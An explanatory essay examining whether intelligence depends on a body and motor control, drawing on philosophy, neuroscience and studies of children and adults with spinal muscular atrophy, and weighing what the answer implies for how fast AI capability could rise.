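# Whether intelligence depends on a body and motor control, and what the answer means for a rapid AI takeoff

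## What does it mean for intelligence to depend on a body?

Embodied cognition is a research programme in psychology, philosophy, robotics and artificial intelligence. Its members hold that an agent's body, and how that body interacts with its surroundings, account for much of what an older tradition, computationalism, attributed to the brain alone. Computationalism treats thinking as a kind of computation and the brain as the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes the programme as a former fringe movement that now reaches every area of cognitive science, and as a collection of claims that sometimes contradict one another.

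Whether intelligence needs a body matters for forecasts of AI. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learned mostly from text and have no limbs. If intelligence needs a body, these systems should hit a limit, and a machine that got past it might have to learn at the pace of the physical world. If it doesn't, there may be fewer obstacles between a modest AI and one far beyond human ability. Both arguments are imprecise because "needs a body" has at least four meanings.

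### Turing's machine without a body

In *Intelligent Machinery*, written in 1948 and published in 1968, Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine by replacing each part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which Turing noted would endanger ordinary citizens. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to succeed, but much too slow and impracticable. He proposed instead to see how far one could get with a brain that had more or less no body, and at most organs of sight, speech and hearing.

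Turing listed five fields in which such a brain could work: games such as chess and poker, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography, and mathematics. He judged them mainly by how little contact with the outside world they required. A chess machine needs only "eyes" good enough to tell positions apart on a special board, and some way to announce its moves. Games and cryptography did best by this test, followed by translation and mathematics, and he preferred the branches of mathematics that make little use of diagrams. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the five because it is the most human, but he suspected that it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible.

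Turing was wrong about feasibility. Machines without legs can now work with language, the field he thought needed them most. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point to language models that pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They treat these models as an existence proof that the statistics of an enormous quantity of text are enough to predict language masterfully. Whether the models understand what they produce is a separate question.

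### Intelligence, embodiment, grounding

Intelligence here means the ability to learn and to solve new problems across many domains. There is no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can decide whether intelligence depends on a body. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for it with ten equally weighted abilities taken from human psychometrics, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors", although their speed tests include reaction time and moving a pointer. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could score 95% on this kind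 of test and still lack motor control.

Other researchers find that definition too narrow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions built on "cognitive tasks" because they seem to exclude physical tasks like locomotion, and instead favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) uses a still broader definition, which covers any adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment.

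Whether a machine without legs counts as intelligent may depend only on whether the definition includes skills like walking, so the label doesn't show whether something without a body can reason. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) take a sensible middle position on the everyday use of the word. Nobody calls a particular person intelligent for having learned to walk, or a particular pigeon for finding its way home, because nearly every member of the species can do it. They still list embodiment among the ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements. On the definition used here, walking itself doesn't count as intelligence, but learning to operate an unfamiliar body counts in the same way as solving any other new problem.

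Embodiment means having a body whose senses and movements connect an agent to its surroundings. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) calls for a physical body that allows both sensing and motor control. Motor control is how a nervous system or a controller selects, times and corrects movements. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes a closed loop in which the agent perceives, decides, acts, and perceives what its action did. It rejects the idea that adding a large model to a robot is enough.

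Such a loop can also run inside a computer, and authors disagree about whether that counts as embodiment. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, count sensorimotor engagement with a virtual environment as embodiment, while Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Some of the disagreement between "AGI needs embodiment" and "intelligence does not need embodiment" is therefore about what the word means. From here on, "body" means a physical body unless the text calls it simulated.

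An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, whether physical, such as moving an arm, or virtual, such as opening a file. Grounding is the connection between an agent's internal symbols or states and the things they are about. Ma and Narayanan say grounding requires consistent, causal ties to something outside the symbols. On this account, a file name is grounded for a program if deleting the file makes the next attempt to read it fail and the program can detect the failure. Bodies provide plenty of grounding, but whether anything else provides enough is one of the main points in dispute.

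### Four claims

The *origin claim* is that brains evolved because they moved bodies. But the reason an organ evolved does not determine what it can do now. Fingers, for example, can play the piano, although they did not evolve to do so.

The *developmental claim* is that an agent must move and sense to become intelligent, perhaps because reaching, dropping and crawling supply the first concepts, which later ones build on. Once the agent has those concepts, it might remain intelligent without moving.

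According to the *constitutive claim*, bodily activity is part of what thinking is, so there is no thought without it. Most of the philosophical argument depends on the difference between a part and a mere cause. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, illustrate it with a car. A motor is part of what makes something a car, but fuel is not, since a car with an empty tank is still a car. The Stanford entry uses a scone, in which baking powder is an ingredient and the hot oven only makes the scone rise.

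On the strict reading that Newen and Gallagher set out, a feature constitutes a kind of thought only if that kind of thought could not occur without it in any possible world. A single clear counterexample would therefore show that the feature does not constitute that kind of thought. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse their opponents of wrongly inferring that the body is part of thinking from the fact that it affects thinking. In their example, a spinning bowling ball knocks down the pins through its contact with the surface of the alley, but the spinning does not extend into the alley or the pins.

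Defenders reply that they never claimed every cause of thinking is part of it. When someone works out an idea by writing, the paper is part of a loop of scribbling, reading and thinking, but the scratching sound of the pencil is not. Some go further and redefine constitution as tight two-way causal interaction. This protects the claim from easy counterexamples but makes it harder to say what would refute it. Newen and Gallagher think the debate can't be resolved until the parties agree on the central concepts.

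They also distinguish weak from strong embodiment. In weak embodiment, thinking uses the brain's sensory and motor areas. Hearing the verb "kick", for example, is accompanied by activity in the area for the foot. In strong embodiment, thinking also involves things outside the brain, such as posture, movement or the gut. The distinction matters for the cases below because losing the use of the muscles could impair thought only if embodiment is strong.

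The *practical claim* is that intelligence achieves nothing without a means to act. Tan and Jaiswal defend a version of it when they write that AGI without a broad range of real-world actions would be "a lot less useful or meaningful". They answer the objection that motor control belongs to robotics rather than AGI by arguing that the same reasoning would let one exclude vision and language too. By itself, the practical claim concerns what a mind can bring about and doesn't show that intelligence itself depends on a body, since a chess player who cannot lift a piece can still name the winning move.

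None of the four claims entails another. For example, a being assembled fully grown, with a working body, could satisfy the constitutive claim while being a counterexample to the developmental one. But writers often conflate the claims. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states its embodiment constraint as a constitutive claim, then bases much of its case on how sensorimotor experience shapes development. The psychologist Esther Thelen and her colleagues wrote that cognition "arises from bodily interactions with the world". The Stanford entry notes that a computationalist could accept that sentence, since the inputs to a computation often come from the body.

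### The parts of the brain

Testing these claims on people requires some anatomy, because paralysis can leave most of the machinery of movement intact. Six parts matter most:

- **Cortex:** the folded outer sheet of the brain, involved in perception, movement, language and reasoning.
- **Motor cortex:** a strip of the cortex towards the back of the frontal lobe, which sends commands for voluntary movement down to the brainstem and spinal cord.
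- **Cerebellum:** the structure at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons, long linked to coordinating movement.
- **Basal ganglia:** clusters of neurons deep in the brain that help to select actions and to form habits.
- **Brainstem:** the stalk between brain and spinal cord, which controls breathing and carries most motor commands on their way to the body.
- **Motor neurons:** cells in the brainstem and spinal cord whose fibres reach the muscles and make them contract.

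### Four cases

The origin claim implies nothing about any individual mind, so the table leaves it out. The other three come apart as follows.

| Case | If the developmental claim is true | If the constitutive claim is true, for movement | If the practical claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult with paralysis after an injury | Thought survives, since the movement came earlier | Thought fails along with movement | Thought has effects only through speech, helpers or devices |
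| A child who has never moved | Intelligence fails to develop | Thought that needs movement never occurs | As for the adult |
| A program that acts only on files | No intelligence, unless virtual action can replace movement | No thought, with the same exception | Effects reach as far as the files do |
| A simulated brain with a simulated body | Intelligence can develop if simulated movement counts | Thought can occur if simulated movement counts | No effects outside the simulation until someone connects it |

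An adult with a severed spinal cord is a good but limited test of the constitutive claim, and doesn't test the developmental one. Such a person still has a heartbeat, a gut and a face, so a theorist who thinks intelligence depends on physiology rather than movement can expect thought to survive. The motor cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum are also still there. Clear thinking after such an injury would show that thought can go on without most movement, but not that it can go on without the circuits that control movement.

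Children who cannot move are the best test of the developmental claim. The test isolates movement fairly well, but not completely, because these children still see, hear and feel, and other people carry them around.

Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent much like the file-bound program, but with internet access. It is a language model on a server that keeps files as its memory and writes code to make its own tools. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience, and argue that an agent can have all four without a body so long as its symbols are grounded. In their example, the agent has to earn a certain sum of money in a fixed time by selling code fixes or small software tools. A cooperative human transfers money, verifies identity and gets past the checks that websites use to keep bots out. Because the agent relies on someone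 with a body for these steps, the example better supports the claim that it can think without a body than the claim that it can act without one. Ma and Narayanan also admit that other definitions of intelligence could lead to other conclusions. A defender of the developmental claim could also reply that language models learned from text by people who had bodies, and so received the benefit of bodily experience second-hand.

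The simulated brain has no physical body, but it still has motor control because it selects, times and corrects movements. If that satisfies the developmental and constitutive claims, neither claim requires a robot, and a simulated childhood could take fewer years than a real one.

### Takeoff and the two inferences

Takeoff is the transition from AI at or below roughly human ability to AI far above it. It is fast if it takes days to months, and unexpected if it comes with little warning. Speed and warning are independent. Researchers might correctly predict a sudden jump after watching AI improve for a decade, while slow progress inside one secretive laboratory could surprise everyone else.

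The measured length of a takeoff also depends on its starting point. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a measure that runs from AI able to do 20% of jobs to AI able to do all of them. Its median estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level AI is 10^35 operations, compared with 10^24 for the AI of the time, and it puts the gap between 20% and 100% at no more than about nine powers of ten. Comparing the brain sizes and neuron counts of less and more able people suggests a gap of less than one power of ten. Converting these gaps in computing power into months or years requires further assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms improve. The endpoint also depends on which jobs count, since a takeoff that includes plumbing and nursing is not complete until machines can do physical work, while one limited to cognitive tasks can finish without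 robots.

One argument against a fast AI takeoff is that intelligence needs a body. This argument also assumes that bodies are slow to build or to learn with, and its strength depends on which claim "needs" refers to. The origin claim gives it no support. Under the developmental claim, one machine might have to learn slowly through a body, as a child does, but its owners could then copy what it had learned into thousands of others. Under the constitutive claim, every copy would need its own body, though perhaps a simulated one. Under the practical claim, the need for a body could delay an AI's effects on the world without slowing the growth of its intelligence.

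The opposing inference is that a fast takeoff is plausible because intelligence is separable from the body and evolution did not build the brain for intelligence alone. A brain spends part of its resources on moving, breathing and staying alive, so engineers who cared only about reasoning could drop those functions and do better without them. If that is right, there is room for intelligence above the human level, and perhaps a human-level machine could use fewer resources than a brain. But it would not follow that anyone could build far more intelligent machines within months. That would require each further gain in intelligence to come easily, which we can't infer from the brain's other functions. Separability also has no direct bearing on how much warning there would be, which depends on whether weaker or less efficient versions of the same machine appear first and on who is watching when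 they do.

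## Why do some researchers think that intelligence needs a body?

The four main arguments that intelligence needs a body start from the evolution of brains, the meaning of symbols, the nature of perception, and the fact that every agreed example of intelligence has a body. They support different claims, most of which are weaker than "intelligence needs a body".

### Wolpert and the sea squirt

The neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert (2011), in *The real reason for brains*, argued that we have brains "for one reason and one reason only", which is to produce adaptable and complex movements. His argument runs roughly like this:

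1. Apart from sweating, animals can affect the world only by contracting muscles. Even speech, writing and gestures work this way.
2. A memory or a perception gives an animal no evolutionary advantage unless it changes how the animal later moves.
3. So brains evolved to control movement, and memory and thought evolved because they helped.

Wolpert argues that brains evolved to control movement. He notes that trees and grass have no brains, but his "clinching evidence" is the sea squirt. The young animal swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests its own brain for food.

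The story is only half true, because the adult grows another brain. The larva probably has just 177 neurons in its brain, and most of them do degenerate when it settles, according to Rogier Mars in *The Fox, the Shrew, and You*, a 2026 book on brain evolution. *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* describes how larval cells that are not neurons act as stem cells and produce most of the adult's neurons. Mackie and Burighel put the adult's brain at about ten times the size of the larva's in a 2005 review, quoted in the NeuroDojo blog post *Sea squirt myths busted* (2008). Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues (2026) mapped gene activity in three adults in *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization* and found a brain with distinct regions, including an outer layer rich in the genes that neurons use for signalling.

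Mars explains that the adult animal, though stuck to a rock, uses its brain to help control how fast water passes through its body, and takes in more water when food is scarce. This undermines Wolpert's example, because it shows that a brain can be useful to an animal that never moves from place to place. It weakens his thesis less, because pumping water also takes muscles. Mars thinks brains evolved for foraging, specifically for getting energy-rich food scattered across space and time. On that view, movement is a means of getting food, and working out where the food will be could matter as much as getting there.

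Even if Wolpert is right about every brain that ever evolved, his argument establishes only the origin claim. An organ can do things it didn't evolve to do, as when fingers play the piano. Evolution could select for thought only through its effects on muscles, because animals had almost no other output. A computer can display a proof or send a payment without muscles. A lot of thought can also lead to very little movement, as when a mathematician thinks for a year and then types ten pages. Wolpert's first premise does give some support to the practical claim, since a mind with no output would change nothing.

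Wolpert's laboratory work suggests a more interesting link between movement and thought. Signals from the senses are noisy and commands to the muscles take time, so the brain has to predict, because if it waited for feedback it would always act too late. Tennis players judging where a ball will bounce combine what they see with their experience of where such balls usually land. Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the two. For each possible landing spot, it multiplies the spot's probability given past experience by the probability of seeing what the player now sees if the ball were heading there, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Wolpert reports that people learning new movement skills combine the two sources in this way.

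The brain also predicts the sensations that its own commands will cause, and subtracts them. In one of Wolpert's experiments, people moved one hand back and forth while a robot reproduced the movement as a stroke on their other palm. The longer the experimenters delayed the stroke, the more it tickled. With a delay of about a fifth of a second, it tickled as much as a stroke the person hadn't caused.

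If thinking reuses this machinery for prediction, controlling a body may have helped make people intelligent. The neurobiologist Michael Shadlen, who has collaborated with Wolpert, says in the Kavli Foundation's *Smart Moves* that anyone who wants to explain abstract thought has to consider how brains control bodies. Bayes' rule, however, works equally well for a doctor interpreting a mammogram. The experiments show that brains use prediction to move, but they don't show whether a system could learn to predict just as well from some other task.

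### Symbols and what they stand for

Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary will look up one unfamiliar word and find only more unfamiliar words. The Blog of the APA's *I, Large Language Model* (2025) retells this example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who used it in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem. His target was the view, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had put forward in 1976, that manipulating symbols by rules is enough for general intelligence. As an argument for embodiment, it goes:

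1. A system thinks only if its symbols mean something to the system itself, and not merely to the people who read its output.
2. Symbols cannot get this meaning from other symbols alone.
3. The only other source is sensing, and acting on, the things they stand for.
4. So a thinking system needs senses and some way to act.

*What General Intelligence Requires* summarizes Harnad's 2024 argument that training a model on images as well as text isn't enough, because it only replaces the model's dictionary with a Chinese–image dictionary, in which the images are more encoded data.

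The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the same tradition in 1991 from the engineering side. Robots of the time usually sensed their surroundings, built an internal model, made a plan and then acted. Brooks instead divided control among many simple routines that each linked sensing directly to action, with no central model. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, quote his slogan that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description that may be out of date. Such a robot avoids Harnad's problem because it has no stored symbols to ground. The approach suits walking around a room, but it is harder to see how it would help with planning next year's budget, because a robot can't observe the future.

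Ma and Narayanan dispute the third premise. They agree that intelligence needs grounding, but deny that symbols have to be grounded in physical things. Their argument depends on whether each of their four properties of intelligence can exist without a body.

An agent with motivation has to rank some states of its world above others. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traces this ranking to homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a complicated environment, and that a digital agent could have a comparably difficult goal and environment. They would call a program intelligent even if it didn't care about anything, as long as it followed instructions and achieved its goals effectively.

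In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, think the danger of having a body matters in itself. An organism's senses, limbs and decision-making are parts of the world it acts in, so the world can damage them, sometimes permanently. In much of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the agent starts again after a failure. An agent that can't start again benefits from keeping its options open. The researchers measure this with empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent can influence the variety of future states, and which falls to zero at death. They argue that keeping options open for a long time requires a causal model of the world that still works in new situations, so mortality would produce both motivation and general intelligence.

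This is a proposal, and the plan for testing it uses simulation. In one example, a simulated agent must find some resource to keep its eyesight. If a simulated risk like this counts, motivation doesn't require a physical body, though it may require having something to lose, which a program can have.

Prediction is the easiest case. Ma and Narayanan think it doesn't even require grounding, since language models predict text from the statistics of text.

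Causal understanding takes more than observation. Rafiee and Sutton borrow the example of a system that has watched enough traffic lights to predict green, yellow, red, but has learned nothing that would help when a light breaks and someone has to respond. Ma and Narayanan accept that an agent must act and observe the results to learn what causes what. Children do this with their hands, and *What General Intelligence Requires* cites work by Alison Gopnik and colleagues showing it in two-year-olds. But a program can do it without a body, by changing one line of code, running the code again and checking whether the error disappears. It even has one advantage over a toddler, because it can restore everything to its earlier state and change one thing at a time.

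A program that learns this way learns mostly about programs. Ma and Narayanan point to AI systems that learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual data alone, but they concede that this is extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only tractable way to acquire physical intuition. They argue that a digital agent doesn't need this intuition, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment. This definition seems too broad, since a chess program would meet it. If intelligence means solving new problems across many domains, an agent that can't reason about spilled water is missing part of it, though it could still be highly intelligent in other domains.

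The last property, learning from experience, requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Reinforcement learning programs have done this well enough to surpass people at chess and Go and to discover faster ways to multiply matrices. These tasks all have a reliable score that is easy to compute. Many other tasks don't, but the lack of such a score makes learning hard for agents with bodies too.

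So a system without a body can have all four properties, though it loses the most in causal understanding of the physical world. This doesn't quite prove Ma and Narayanan's conclusion, because they establish the properties one at a time, often with different systems. A critic could say that only a body brings them together. Their imagined agent that earns money online has all four, but a thought experiment can't show that anyone could build it. They also expect AI to arise first in embodied form, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to create. So even these opponents of embodiment leave room for the claim that a body may be needed in practice to develop intelligence.

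Ma and Narayanan are less convincing on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through physical experience and can't put into words. They reply in part with a theorem from signal processing that sampling a signal at more than twice its highest frequency captures it completely. This addresses the worry that digital data are too coarse, but it doesn't help with knowledge that nobody has recorded.

Harnad's problem could support either the developmental or the constitutive claim, depending on how sensing is supposed to give symbols meaning. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, distinguishes causal from constitutive grounding. If a symbol needs only the right history of sensory contact, the grounding is causal and the argument supports the developmental claim, so someone who lost every sense could go on thinking. If the contact has to continue, the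 grounding is constitutive and the argument supports the constitutive claim. The history can also run through other people. Chalmers points out that someone who has only read about Barack Obama can think about him, because a chain of causes connects Obama to the name on the page. Much of what people know about distant places and dead people is grounded this way.

### Perception as skilled movement

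Defenders of enactivism, a branch of the embodied cognition programme, hold that perceiving is something an organism does, and that it consists in mastering sensorimotor contingencies, the patterns by which movement changes sensation. For example, a person feels little of a cloth's weave until they move a finger across it. When the eyes move left, things in the visual field shift right. Turning the head changes the timing and loudness of a sound at each ear, which helps the listener locate its source.

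Rafiee and Sutton apply this account to AI. Sutton is a co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and the two of them think that method comes closer to the enactive view than most, because the agent gathers its own data by acting. It still falls short in their eyes, partly because a designer chooses the reward. The argument from perception to embodiment has three premises:

1. Perceiving consists in mastering how one's movements change one's sensations.
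2. Those patterns depend on the particular body, including its joints, muscles and sense organs.
3. Thinking cannot be separated from perceiving and acting.

If all three are true, the body is part of thinking, which is the constitutive claim. Rafiee and Sutton accept that conclusion and say the body is what makes perception possible. They cite robotics research in which changing a robot's shape significantly changed what it could perceive.

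That research is good evidence that perception depends on the body, but it doesn't show that the body is part of perception, because something can affect a process without being part of it. For example, changing a camera's lens changes what an image-recognition program can identify, but hardly anyone would call the lens part of the program's reasoning.

People go on seeing and hearing when they keep still, which is a further difficulty for enactivists. They can reply that perception requires mastery of the patterns, and that someone can have this mastery without using it at the time. This is a reasonable answer, but if the mastery is something the brain has learned and stored, movement may be only how the brain acquired it, and the constitutive claim becomes the developmental one.

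The third premise is the hardest to defend. Chalmers distinguishes the weak thesis that bodily action is part of some thinking from the strong thesis that it is part of all thinking, and he finds the weak one much more plausible. His example is arithmetic, which may need mental action but doesn't seem to need a capacity for bodily action. Enactivists have a good case that bodily action is part of feeling cloth, but they need a separate argument to show that it is part of proving theorems.

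Rafiee and Sutton also leave open what counts as embodiment in AI and ask whether a software agent with tools might qualify. If it does, their view allows for intelligence without a physical body.

### The argument from precedent

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of an August 2025 workshop, hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. It also says that complex behaviour in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with the more advanced behaviour of humans.

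Every intelligent animal would have a body even if thought didn't require one, because a brain that can't eat or reproduce leaves no descendants. The probability of what we observe is therefore close to 1 whether or not intelligence requires a body, so by Bayes' rule the observation barely changes the odds between the two hypotheses. Adding octopuses and dolphins to the sample doesn't help, since they have bodies too. All these animals also have cells and a metabolism, and the same reasoning would imply that intelligence requires those as well. Ma and Narayanan object on similar grounds that we can't infer what intelligence requires from the features that existing intelligent agents happen to have.

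The word "agreed" causes another problem. People who think intelligence needs a body won't agree that a machine without one is intelligent, so they won't accept it as a counterexample. *NeuroAI and Beyond* allows that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggests that embodiment may be key to the "actual" kind. Unless there is an independent test for the difference, no machine without a body could count against the hypothesis.

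Precedent shows that the embodied route to intelligence works, which gives engineers a reason to try it. It doesn't show what the body contributed, so it doesn't particularly support the developmental or constitutive claim. Even if the hypothesis were true, it wouldn't require a robot, because *NeuroAI and Beyond* defines embodiment to include simulated systems.

### Minds that have never sensed anything

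There are no thinkers without bodies in nature, so philosophers have imagined them. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man created fully formed and floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs. Chalmers notes that the floating man still has the capacity to see and feel, even if he isn't using it. Chalmers's own "pure thinker" has no mental imagery and has never had any senses, including a sense of its own body.

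He argues that we can conceive of such a being, and that whatever we can conceive of is possible unless there is a reason to think it isn't. He looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the environment, tools, the body or action. He finds that each theory is plausible for some thoughts but implausible when extended to all of them. The pure thinker could do arithmetic, and perhaps prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could also think about itself, about causes, and about the possibility that something outside it produces its thoughts.

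Chalmers doubts that a thinker without senses could fully grasp red, pain, walking or dancing. It couldn't think about water or Obama in the ordinary way, since it has no connection to either. Giving it language would fix much of this, because a chain of causes connects each word to what it refers to, but the thinker still wouldn't understand red as a sighted person does.

On the strict reading, the constitutive claim says that thought without a body could not occur in any possible world, so it is false if pure thinkers are possible. But Chalmers calls his quick arguments "far from conclusive", and they assume that conceivability is a good guide to possibility. Someone who thinks that science could discover a hidden bodily ingredient in all thinking, much as chemists discovered what water is made of, will not accept that assumption. Chalmers replies that a being that lacked the hidden ingredient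 but did everything we ordinarily require of a thinker would be on a par with one.

We also learn little about how to produce a pure thinker from knowing that one is possible. Chalmers knows of no human who lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think. The developmental claim could therefore hold for humans, and perhaps for any machine that has to learn as humans do, even if a pure thinker is possible in principle.

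*What General Intelligence Requires* reaches a similar position, although it lists embodiment among the constraints on general intelligence. It concludes that the strong claim, that a system without a body can never be generally intelligent, "goes beyond the available evidence". It defends a moderate claim, that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. Part of its evidence comes from work on metaphor by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. People talk about understanding as grasping and about time as movement through space, which suggests that they built these abstract concepts out of physical ones.

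But this evidence is about how people acquired their concepts, so it doesn't show that concepts cannot be acquired in other ways. Chalmers cites research by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that models trained only on text arrange colours and directions in nearly the same way as models that also process images. If the moderate claim is right, people who have never been able to reach, grasp or walk should have trouble with the concepts that those movements supposedly build.

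## Do people who have never been able to move think normally?

Some of them do. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan (1965–2009) had quadriplegia all his life and typed with a pointer strapped to his forehead. He published poems, a novel and a prize-winning memoir, so crawling, grasping and walking can't be the only way to acquire concepts.

One gifted writer can't show how often intelligence develops without movement, or whether it develops a little less well. Most of the systematic evidence on these questions comes from spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a genetic disease that destroys motor neurons but leaves the senses intact. People with SMA lack a working copy of the gene SMN1, so their cells make too little of a protein that motor neurons need. A backup gene, SMN2, supplies a small amount of it, and people with more copies of SMN2 usually have a milder disease.

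Doctors classify SMA by when it starts and what the child can do. Without treatment, children with type 1 show symptoms within six months of birth and never sit unaided. Those with type 2 sit but never walk, and those with type 3 walk, at least for a time. Most children with type 1 used to die before age two. Ventilators and feeding tubes kept some alive longer, and since 2016 doctors have had treatments that raise the level of the missing protein.

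### Normal intelligence with very little movement

Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, reviewed 23 studies. In the largest, von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and adolescents with SMA. Their average IQ on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns, was 109.6, compared with a population average of 100. The researchers also compared them with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children, and found normal intelligence in all three types of SMA. The adolescents with SMA did better than the healthy ones, perhaps because they had put more effort into knowledge and mental skills to make up for what they couldn't do physically.

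*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) points out a problem with the sample. Of the initial 261 patients, 128 had died, mostly from type 1. Only 18 of the 96 children had type 1, and some of those were borderline type 2. So the result comes mainly from children who could sit up, and some who could walk.

Even so, children with type 2 SMA are a useful test of the idea that people build abstract concepts out of bodily ones. They have never walked, so they should have trouble with space if children learn about space by moving through it. Polido and colleagues describe three small experiments by Rivière, Lécuyer and their collaborators. In one, the experimenters hid a toy in one of three cups and then turned the table through 180 degrees, and twelve two-year-olds with SMA found it as well as healthy children did. In another, 14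 children with SMA did better than healthy children at finding a toy that the experimenter had moved out of sight, although weak muscles may have helped by stopping them from grabbing at the first cloth they thought of. In the last, 12 children with SMA understood words like "above" and "near" as well as other children did, and were better at producing the French for "behind" and "in front of". A modest delay could easily go undetected in groups this small, but there is no sign of a large one.

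Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, studied 22 children who were much closer to complete paralysis. The children were 3 to 11 years old, all had type 1, and none had received the new treatments. None could sit unaided, all used a ventilator, and 20 had a feeding tube into the stomach.

In Raven's matrices, a child looks at a pattern with a piece missing and normally points to one of six pieces that might complete it. These children couldn't point reliably, so the examiner pointed to each piece in turn while the child signalled yes or no with an eyebrow, a sound or an eye movement. The parents had taught the examiner their child's signals beforehand.

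The median IQ was 120 and the lowest was 100. The ten children with the most severe subtypes did as well as the twelve with the mildest. Zappa and colleagues also scored each child's movement from 0 to 64. The correlation between movement and IQ was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The two oldest children, aged 10 and 11, had no functional speech and scored 3 and 4 for movement. Both had IQs of 110. Thirteen children also finished a grammar test in which they matched spoken sentences to pictures. Their median result was average for their age.

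An IQ of 120 is probably too high an estimate for type 1 as a whole. Raven's matrices test only one kind of reasoning, there was no control group, and an examiner who points to the answers one by one can give hints without meaning to. The selection of children matters more, because 74 children with type 1 came to the clinic over five years and only 22 are in the results. Eligible children needed a reliable way to say yes and no, which excluded any whose intelligence had developed too little for that.

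This makes the study a poor guide to how often children with type 1 develop normally. The limitation matters much less for testing the strict developmental claim that a child who can hardly move should not become intelligent at all. One clear exception is enough to refute that claim, and Zappa and colleagues found several.

The evidence on adults is mostly reassuring too. In *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function*, Mix, Schreiber-Katz and colleagues (2021) compared 31 adults who had type 2 or 3 with 19 healthy adults. They found no significant difference in memory, language, spatial ability, reading emotions from people's eyes, or executive function, which covers planning, flexible thinking and self-control. The patients with the weakest muscles did best on executive function, but it was the only one of several abilities related to movement, so this could be chance.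 In another study that Gnazzo and colleagues reviewed, 15 adults with type 2 scored about 90 on working memory and on perceptual reasoning, somewhat below the average of 100. Two studies of adults with type 3 found weaker executive function than in healthy people.

### Lower scores in treated children

Children who have had the new treatments have done worse. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 children with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months, who had all started treatment after their symptoms appeared. On the Bayley scales, a standard set of tasks for toddlers where the average score is 100, their median score was 85 for cognition and 80 for language. Fourteen scored below 85 on cognition.

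Fine motor skill (use of the hands) had a correlation of 0.647 with cognition, and adjusting for gross motor function (control of the head, trunk and limbs) barely changed this. Gross motor function itself had no significant correlation with cognition. The 14 low scorers had moved less well before treatment, but Biagi and colleagues made many comparisons and are cautious about this one. They suggest that toddlers may form their first concepts partly by reaching for objects and handling them, which would explain why only fine motor skill was significantly correlated with cognition.

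*Cognitive function in SMA patients with 2 or 3 SMN2 copies* (Steffens, Weiss and colleagues) found below-normal cognition in 11 of 20 treated children. Those who had reached more motor milestones did better, which is hard to reconcile with Biagi's study of toddlers, which did not find a link between gross motor function and cognition. Children who needed help with breathing or feeding were more likely to have cognitive problems.

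A few cases are severe. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a girl and a boy whose IQs were 40 or below on standard tests. After 18 months of age the girl could follow only simple instructions, and the boy didn't recognise familiar objects. Brain scans showed enlarged fluid-filled spaces in both children and scattered abnormalities in the boy's white matter, the tissue that connects different parts of the brain. Treatment, which began at ages 4.8 and 6.6, didn't improve their scores.

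### Is lack of movement to blame?

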